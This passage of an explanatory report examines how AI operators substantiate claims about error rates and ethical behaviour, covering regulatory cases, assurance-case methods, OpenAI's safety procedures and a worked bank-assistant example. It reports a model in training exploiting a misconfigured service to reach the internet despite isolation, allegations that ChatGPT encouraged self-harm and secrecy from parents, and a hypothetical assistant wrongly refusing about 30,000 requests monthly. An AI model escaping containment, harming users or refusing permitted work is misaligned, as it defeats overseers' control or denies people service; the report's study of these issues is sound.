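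The FTC has since made its order against Workado final. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The timeliness requirement would matter most to an operator that updates its system often.

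Federal enforcement has become narrower under President Trump. According to DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), the FTC has retreated from restricting AI tools because someone might misuse them, but still pursues companies that make false statements about their products. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In July 2026, it proposed a policy under which a company would not necessarily break the law if its system produced wrong outputs, but could do so by misrepresenting how likely they are. A published violation rate is a statement of that likelihood. However, the FTC (2026) presented the proposal mainly as a response to companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons, so it is unclear how actively the agency would use it against a misleadingly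 low error rate.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled a case with Pieces Technologies about an AI error rate. The Dallas company sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment for medical staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers.

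Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). The two limits are equal. A hallucination here is a false or misleading output.

After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General's Office announced that these metrics were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. It also argued that Pieces had put the public interest at risk because hospitals were supplying real patients' data during treatment, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). A doctor who believed the advertised rate might reasonably check the summaries less carefully.

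The settlement lasts five years and includes no fine. Whenever Pieces cites a metric or benchmark for its generative AI in marketing, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can instead have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces also agreed to tell customers about the product's known limitations and misuse that could increase the risk of harm.

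Pieces denied breaking the law. It told the HIPAA Journal, a health privacy publication, that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also pointed out that Texas could cancel the agreement after a year if the company asked. While the agreement is in force, a breach would count as proof of a violation unless the company could rebut it (*Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, Public.Law). The same section lets the state reopen the matter at any time.

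The settlement did not establish the true error rate, so it is poor evidence that Pieces' product was dangerous, but it is better evidence of what a regulator expects to see alongside such a number. A hospital can't tell from the advertised figure alone what "severe" means or what the denominator was. If the rate was one per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain at most 54 severe errors. If it was one per 100,000 statements and each summary contained 20 statements, they could contain 1,080.

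By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 reviewed summaries without a severe error to support its claim with 95% confidence, even with perfect reviewers. It had produced many times that number, but comparing 300,000 summaries with patients' records would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A hospital could judge the claim in a few minutes if it knew how many summaries experts had reviewed.

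### The states' cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In its *Complaint*, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) objects to several kinds of public statement. OpenAI describes safety as "core to our mission" and has assured parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It has also advertised ChatGPT for managing health care, and Florida says the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. Altman has compared one version to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

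Florida cites two studies to challenge these statements. In one, AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. In the other, people using AI to diagnose a medical problem did no better than people without it. Florida also describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. It argues that the safeguards have gaps as well, because parents get alerts only if they have linked their account to their child's, and even then only in limited situations.

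Some of this evidence bears more directly on OpenAI's statements than the rest. The 45% covers several companies' assistants, so it isn't ChatGPT's error rate. Florida also cites a psychiatrist's test that put fictional teenagers' questions to chatbots. The chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month 90% of the time. That figure also pools several chatbots, and a test with invented users can't show how often real teenagers get such replies. The individual cases, if Florida proves them, would show that ChatGPT can fail catastrophically.

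Whether such failures make the assurance to parents deceptive depends on what a reasonable parent would take "safe" to mean. Many parents might expect a safe product not to help a child plan a suicide, even though few would expect it never to fail. OpenAI's statement about its mission is probably harder to challenge because it describes an aim, which by the FTC's standards looks more like an opinion than the promise about teenagers does.

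Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, while appearing compassionate. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. These allegations, like Florida's, remain unproved.

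OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It said that users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. It also cited operational metrics, saying that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

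These metrics don't show whether the accusation is true. If 98 of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and the other two for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes, but the states are mainly concerned with teenagers like those two. The share of conversations with teenagers in distress in which ChatGPT gives harmful replies would be far more relevant, and could support either side.

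### Meta's 20 million removals

A correct figure can still mislead people, as a dispute over COVID-19 vaccine misinformation shows. In 2021, Meta publicised how many items of false content about COVID-19 and the vaccines it had removed, a running total that had passed 20 million. The D.C. Attorney General's Office investigated whether such statements misled users, and in 2024 it published a report based on about 20 of Meta's internal studies.

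The office found that Meta had not adequately disclosed how much misinformation was still online. Facebook group administrators reported struggling to contain it. In one segment of US users, 111 accounts produced half the views of content that might discourage vaccination. Some of that content was legitimate, such as religious objections, so the figure doesn't measure misinformation alone.

A removal total doesn't show how much misinformation remains. Removing 20 million pieces would leave about 5% if users had posted 21 million, but 90% if they had posted 200 million. The total also rises when people post more misinformation, even if the platform gets no better at catching it. An accountant could confirm that Meta had counted its removals correctly, as EY did for some of its later figures, without resolving either problem.

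Meta's policy page on COVID-19 also caused confusion by not defining "misinformation". Meta's own research found that users took the word to include misleading posts as well as false ones, but its rules on removal were narrower. Meta also combined the vaccine figures with those for other COVID-19 content, so nobody outside the company could work out how many vaccine posts it had removed.

The office objected only to how Meta described its rules about which posts were allowed, not to the rules themselves. The investigation ended in a negotiated agreement to publish the studies. Meta had fought a demand for some of the evidence until the District's highest court ruled against the company in September 2023, more than two years after the investigation began. The delay left the information of little use to people deciding in 2021 whether to trust a post about vaccines.

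States also sued Meta over children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state, as Levy reports. Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. Because the settled claims never reached a verdict, other companies can learn little from them about which safety statements a court would find deceptive.

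### What to publish with a metric

The bank is safest if it publishes each figure with enough detail that a customer can't reasonably think the result is better than it is. It should define its terms as customers understand them, or state openly where its definitions differ. If the bank counts only missing fees as violations, it shouldn't advertise "honest loan advice", because borrowers would expect that to cover whether they can afford the loan.

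The denominator for borrowers should be conversations that recommend a loan. Borrowers also need to know how many incomplete recommendations still reach customers, an estimated 500 a month. If the bank announced only that a new filter had blocked 3,000 incomplete recommendations, it would repeat Meta's mistake.

The bank can briefly explain that it drew 50,000 conversations at random in November 2026, had an AI model grade them, and corrected the result for the model's estimated errors. The best estimate is one in 80 loan recommendations, with a range from about one in 250 to one in 38 before allowing for uncertainty about the grader. The bank should name the version tested and say that the figure doesn't show whether any customer lost money. It should put these limits beside the headline figure, because a disclosure in the terms of service may not correct a false impression.

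Stricter rules for published figures could lead companies to publish fewer of them. Pieces has to explain its metrics only if it advertises them, and an operator can't misstate a violation rate it doesn't release. Publishing nothing doesn't fully protect a company, because the FTC also treats some omissions as deceptive, and selling a product implies that the product is fit for its purpose. But a regulator would find it much harder to prove that the bank had misled borrowers by publishing nothing than by advertising 0.02%.

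## Assembling the evidence an ethical claim needs

The bank has a corrected violation rate, an upper limit on severe violations, a trust rating, and plans for red-teaming and an audit. It can show how far these support the words "behaves ethically" by presenting them in an assurance case rather than a list. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states its assumptions and the doubts about it.

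Engineers mostly write assurance cases about safety, and call these safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The UK's offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*).

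### The parts of an assurance case

The bank's rule on loan costs can serve as a small example.

| Part | What it is | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that the case supports, with its scope | In November 2026, version 4.1 recommended a loan without its full cost in at most one in a thousand conversations |
| Sub-claims | Narrower statements that together would establish the claim | The sample represents the month's traffic; the bank knows the grader's error rates; the corrected rate is below the limit |
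| Argument | The reason why the sub-claims, if true, establish the claim | A random sample and a checked grader give a sound estimate for all the traffic |
| Evidence | Records and test results | 50,000 graded conversations with ten flags; the comparison of the grader with human reviewers |
| Assumptions | Whatever the case takes as true without testing it | The archive contains every conversation |
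| Doubts and answers | Reasons why the claim might be false, and what the bank did about each | The flags may be false alarms; no answer yet, because nobody has reread the ten conversations |

Such cases sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework that supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly with evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Once the bank writes down its argument, a critic can challenge it, for instance by pointing out that the sample left out some languages.

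Engineers often draw the case for a claim as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Researchers at the University of York developed the notation in the 1990s. Support for the claim is always provisional, because new evidence can defeat a claim that earlier evidence made reasonable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as a separate component of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence.

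### Evidence for each kind of claim

An operator has to decide which of the four ethical claims it is making before it can build a case.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What operational metrics contribute | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: the system breaks stated rules no more often than a stated rate | A written rule, a limit set in advance, a random sample and a checked grader | Almost everything | A corrected rate whose whole interval lies above the limit |
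| Harm: the system does little harm to users and others | What later happened to users and to other people, compared with similar people whom the system did not affect | Complaints and violations that show where to look | Clearly worse outcomes than in the comparison group, or serious losses that investigators trace to the system |
| Robustness: the system would also behave well in rare, new or hostile situations | Red-teaming with a stated budget, unfamiliar tests, and forecasts checked after release | The record in ordinary use, and how often attacks occur | A success rate for attacks above the stated limit, or a single success if the claim is "never" |
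| Competence: the system recognises what matters morally and acts on it | Unfamiliar cases that differ in one morally relevant or irrelevant detail, and evidence of what drives the answers | Very little, beyond real cases to build tests from | Decisions that often change with irrelevant details or ignore relevant ones |

### An argument pattern for ethics

Porter and colleagues propose a reusable template for ethical assurance cases, called PRAISE. Its main claim is that using a particular system for a particular purpose in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system. Some people may still object unreasonably, as a fraudster would to a bank's scam warnings.

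Someone who follows the pattern first lists every affected group, then records how each group benefits and what risk of harm remains for it. For an imaginary robo-taxi service, Porter and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For the people most directly exposed to the system, the case also covers autonomy, meaning their capacity to live and act for their own reasons. A system can restrict autonomy by nudging people, misinforming them, deciding on grounds they would not consider relevant, operating without their informed consent, or leaving them no way to stop it.

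The argument about justice builds on all this and directly supports the main claim. It requires that the benefits, risks and restrictions be distributed fairly. Transparency supports every step, because readers need enough good information to believe the other arguments.

In the version that Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ethics in conversation*, a system is ruled out if anyone bears only risk, if anyone who gets minimal benefit goes uncompensated for a risk, or if anyone directly at risk has their autonomy unduly restricted. The father who guaranteed his daughter's loan bears only risk if he gains nothing from the assistant but has to repay a loan whose fees it left out. The bank would then have to change the arrangement, for example by sending guarantors the full cost before they sign.

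Critics say that ethical principles for AI are too vague to mean anything, have little connection with engineers' daily work, and come with no means of enforcement. Porter and colleagues answer that their pattern defines its terms, includes a step for trade-offs, and could inform regulators' decisions. This partly answers the charge of vagueness, but the pattern can't force a company to act on the findings. It also doesn't cover who is responsible when something goes wrong, which Porter and colleagues would address in a separate argument.

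### The trial on a hospital telephone assistant

Kaas and colleagues tried the pattern on Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of the UK's National Health Service, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it. Its metrics were good. Compared with an eye specialist's decisions, its sensitivity (recall) was 94% and its false positive rate was 14%. In another study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave it a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

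The team worked through the pattern in four workshops and found problems that patients' ratings could not have revealed. The existing safeguards focused more on patients, hospitals and the developer than on clinicians. If Dora handles the easy calls, clinicians may see only difficult cases and burn out sooner, and trainees lose routine practice. Clinicians might also take the blame for Dora's mistakes, although they had little say in whether to use it.

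Patients who don't speak English well or have complex needs might receive worse care. They might also benefit indirectly, because in one cataract programme the average wait for a follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four. The team suggested letting patients choose a human caller and making clear who is responsible for decisions.

These were interim results, and three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer. Patient representatives and frontline clinicians had not yet taken part, which is a serious gap because the test of acceptability is what affected people could reasonably reject. The team had not settled what makes a harm "unjustified" or a restriction "undue", or how to weigh a patient's convenience against a clinician's stress. The trial is fairly good evidence that the pattern helps people notice neglected groups, though a discussion without it might have found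 the same problems. It is weak evidence that a finished case would show that a system is ethically acceptable.

### An outside assessment of process and outcomes

An operator that makes the case for its own system also judges the evidence for it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for outsiders to assess the system. In the paper's terms, an audit mainly examines a system's results after deployment and looks for faults. Assurance also covers how people designed, built and ran the system, continues throughout its life, and aims to improve it.

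The assessor uses four tools:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for each role, from leaders to affected communities
- a scoring guide that rates process and outcomes separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading"
- a template for the report.

The report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not have enough access to judge. The other three mean that the system failed to meet baseline expectations, met them without evidence of best practice, or met best practice. A separate grade for poor access keeps readers from mistaking a lack of findings for a pass.

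Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One tagged documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four staff. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people involved. The company had started the tagging project partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". On the housing project, a user wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but had no way to get it. An operator without that information can't support a claim about harm, even if its other records are good.

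Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance found the framework broadly sound, though some thought it too general or less suited to general-purpose AI. Experts also suggested adding a role for companies that build on somebody else's model, such as a bank that rents its model. They doubted that companies would volunteer for outside assurance, and one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

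The trials tested only half of the idea, because the team collected no data on either system's outcomes. One system had already been retired, and nobody checked whether the recommendations led to improvements. The team found its experts through professional contacts, and its funders included the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services. The results show that interviews can uncover poor decisions, but they don't yet show that an outsider can use the framework to verify an ethical claim.

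### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for its most advanced models. Its September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The post calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It gives early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, but OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn these into fixed requirements.

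In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company controls risk from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

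The argument for safety changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff then use the model with access to the internet and the company's code, so OpenAI can no longer base the argument on isolation and relies more on alignment tests, filters and monitoring.

An incident at OpenAI in September shows why a case should state its assumptions. OpenAI had assumed that a model in training had no internet access, but the model exploited a misconfigured service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It can now halt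 a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These posts describe OpenAI's procedures but are not safety cases that a reader could check line by line. Outside groups may do some of that checking. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

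A bank that rents an OpenAI model can't use OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to support a claim about loan fees, because the framework deals with catastrophic and systemic risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

### The bank's case

Suppose the bank follows PRAISE, and its main claim is that it is ethically acceptable for retail customers to use version 4.1 in its app. It adds sub-claims about hostile situations and moral competence, because customers might take "behaves ethically" to include both.

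| Sub-claim | Evidence the bank has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves out loan costs in at most one in a thousand of all conversations | An estimate of 0.025%, with an upper end of about 0.05% | Supported |
| It does so in at most one in a thousand conversations that recommend a loan | An estimate of one in 80 | Probably false |
| It does so no more often than the telephone advisers | Nobody has graded the advisers' calls | No evidence |
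| It commits fewer than ten severe violations a month | None in 50,000 conversations, which still allows up to 200 a month | Not established |
| Customers benefit from it | An average rating of 4.6 from the 3% who replied; about 30,000 wrongful refusals a month | Weak |
| Few customers or other people suffer losses because of it | Chat records, which don't show later losses | No evidence |
| Customers remain in control of their decisions | None | No evidence |
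| No group bears an unfair share of the failures | No breakdown by language, age or disability | No evidence |
| It resists fraud and handles unfamiliar requests well | A red-teaming plan without results | No evidence |
| It recognises what matters morally in a case | None | No evidence |

The figures fully support one of the ten sub-claims. The bank hasn't checked most of the others, so this result doesn't show that the assistant is unethical.

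The bank can settle the question in the second row in an afternoon by having two compliance officers reread the ten flagged conversations. If the true violation rate were one in a thousand, the sample's 1,000 or so loan recommendations would contain one violation on average, and would contain four or more only about 2% of the time. If the officers confirm at least four violations, the bank should accept that the assistant exceeded the limit.

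The other gaps need new evidence.

**A severe-harm review.** Ordinary software can search every conversation for some severe violations much faster than the bank could grade the conversations. It could check each account number and balance the assistant mentions against the logged-in customer's accounts, and staff could read every mismatch. This would miss a fraudster logged in with stolen details, so the bank also needs to trace confirmed fraud cases back to any chats that preceded them.

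**Affected non-users.** The bank could interview guarantors of loans that began in a chat and of similar loans that began with a telephone adviser. Suppose 30 of 200 guarantors in the chat group (15%) had not known about a fee, compared with 18 of 200 (9%) in the telephone group. The difference of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of slightly more than 6 points, so it could be due to chance. With 500 people in each group, the margin would be about 4 points, and the same difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The bank should also contact people whose relatives manage their money, without going through those relatives.

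**Hard tests.** Besides carrying out its red-teaming plan, the bank could write 40 pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair differing in one morally relevant detail. In one pair, a son asks to move his mother's savings, first to pay her care home and then to pay off his own car. The assistant should ask further questions only about the second request. Before running the test, the bank might set a pass mark of at least 36 pairs handled correctly. Passing would support a limited competence claim about requests of this kind.

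**Incident records.** The bank needs one register for upheld complaints, near misses and failures that staff notice. Each entry should give the cause, the people affected, whether the grader flagged the conversation, and which sub-claim the incident weakens. If an entry doesn't name the sub-claim, the bank may fix the problem but leave the published claim unchanged.

**Outside replication.** Besides regrading conversations and checking that the archive is complete, the auditor should rerun a random selection of the hard tests.

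For now, the strongest sentence the bank may publish is this:

> We estimate that in November 2026, version 4.1 of our assistant left out part of a loan's cost in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations overall, and in about one in 80 conversations where it recommended a loan.

The bank should always publish both halves together, along with the range and the sampling method. It should not yet use the words "ethical", "safe" or "fair". If ordinary software inserted the full cost into every recommendation and a new sample confirmed that this worked, the bank could publish a much better figure for borrowers, but it would still need evidence for the other rows before making a broader claim.

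### Confirmation bias and false confidence

A team that writes an assurance case for its own product knows which conclusion its employer wants, so it may look mainly for favourable evidence and record only the doubts it can answer. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's argument that safety cases for advanced AI harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Other critics fear that a developer could stop testing as soon as it had one convincing case.

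Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms apply to cases that a developer writes after building the system. In established practice, engineers start with a list of hazards, use it to shape the design, and keep revising the case until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. At the bank, this would mean listing incomplete loan costs as a hazard before building version 4.2 and choosing a design that prevents them.

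This is a good answer to the charge that safety cases replace the search for evidence, but a weaker one to the charge of confirmation bias, because a team can also overlook a hazard at the start. Feakins and colleagues argue from practice in other industries and don't compare AI developers that write safety cases with those that don't. Habli, a co-author, also helped write the PRAISE pattern and the report of its trial.

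Under one proposal, reviewers would read a "risk case", which sets out the dangers, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The bank can get much of the benefit more simply by paying someone outside the product team to find reasons why each sub-claim might be false, and by publishing the doubts that remain unanswered.

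A detailed case can also make readers too confident, because each step looks sound on its own. Suppose the main claim needs all ten sub-claims to be true, and the bank is 95% confident of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The bank should therefore never average its results. A very low rate of missing fees can't make up for having no evidence about guarantors.

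### When to withdraw the claim

The bank's sentence about November 2026 may still be true of that month long after it no longer describes the assistant customers use. The case should therefore state in advance which events would require the bank to stop using the sentence in advertising, and name someone outside the product team who can withdraw it.

The evidence concerns version 4.1, so the claim lapses for current customers when version 4.2 replaces it. It also lapses if the bank changes the assistant's instructions or filters, or if the developer of a rented model updates it. The bank's contract should require the developer to give notice of updates, because the app may look the same afterwards.

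A case made for one use doesn't cover a new use, even if the model is identical. Porter and colleagues' imaginary robo-taxi serves an area five miles wide, and a case for that area wouldn't cover a motorway beyond it. The same applies if the bank lets the assistant transfer money or opens it to small businesses.

If a customer's balance leaks, the bank should suspend its claim of fewer than ten severe violations a month on the day it learns of the leak. One leak doesn't disprove the claim, but the same fault may have exposed other customers. The bank should restore the claim only after finding the cause and searching for other cases.

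Suppose the bank predicts that its new software will reduce incomplete recommendations to one in a thousand, then confirms five in a sample of 1,000. The forecast has failed, and the bank must withdraw any claim based on it. It should do so even if borrowers would accept that rate, because its explanation of why the assistant leaves out fees was probably wrong, and other parts of the case may depend on that explanation.

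The bank should also set an expiry date in case none of these events occurs, because customers and fraudsters change their behaviour even when the assistant stays the same. Blockport reports that OpenAI reconsiders its model reports at least every six months, and revises them sooner if a model's capabilities change or a new integration raises the risk. If the bank's assistant gets a new version every two months, the claim will usually lapse before six months have passed.
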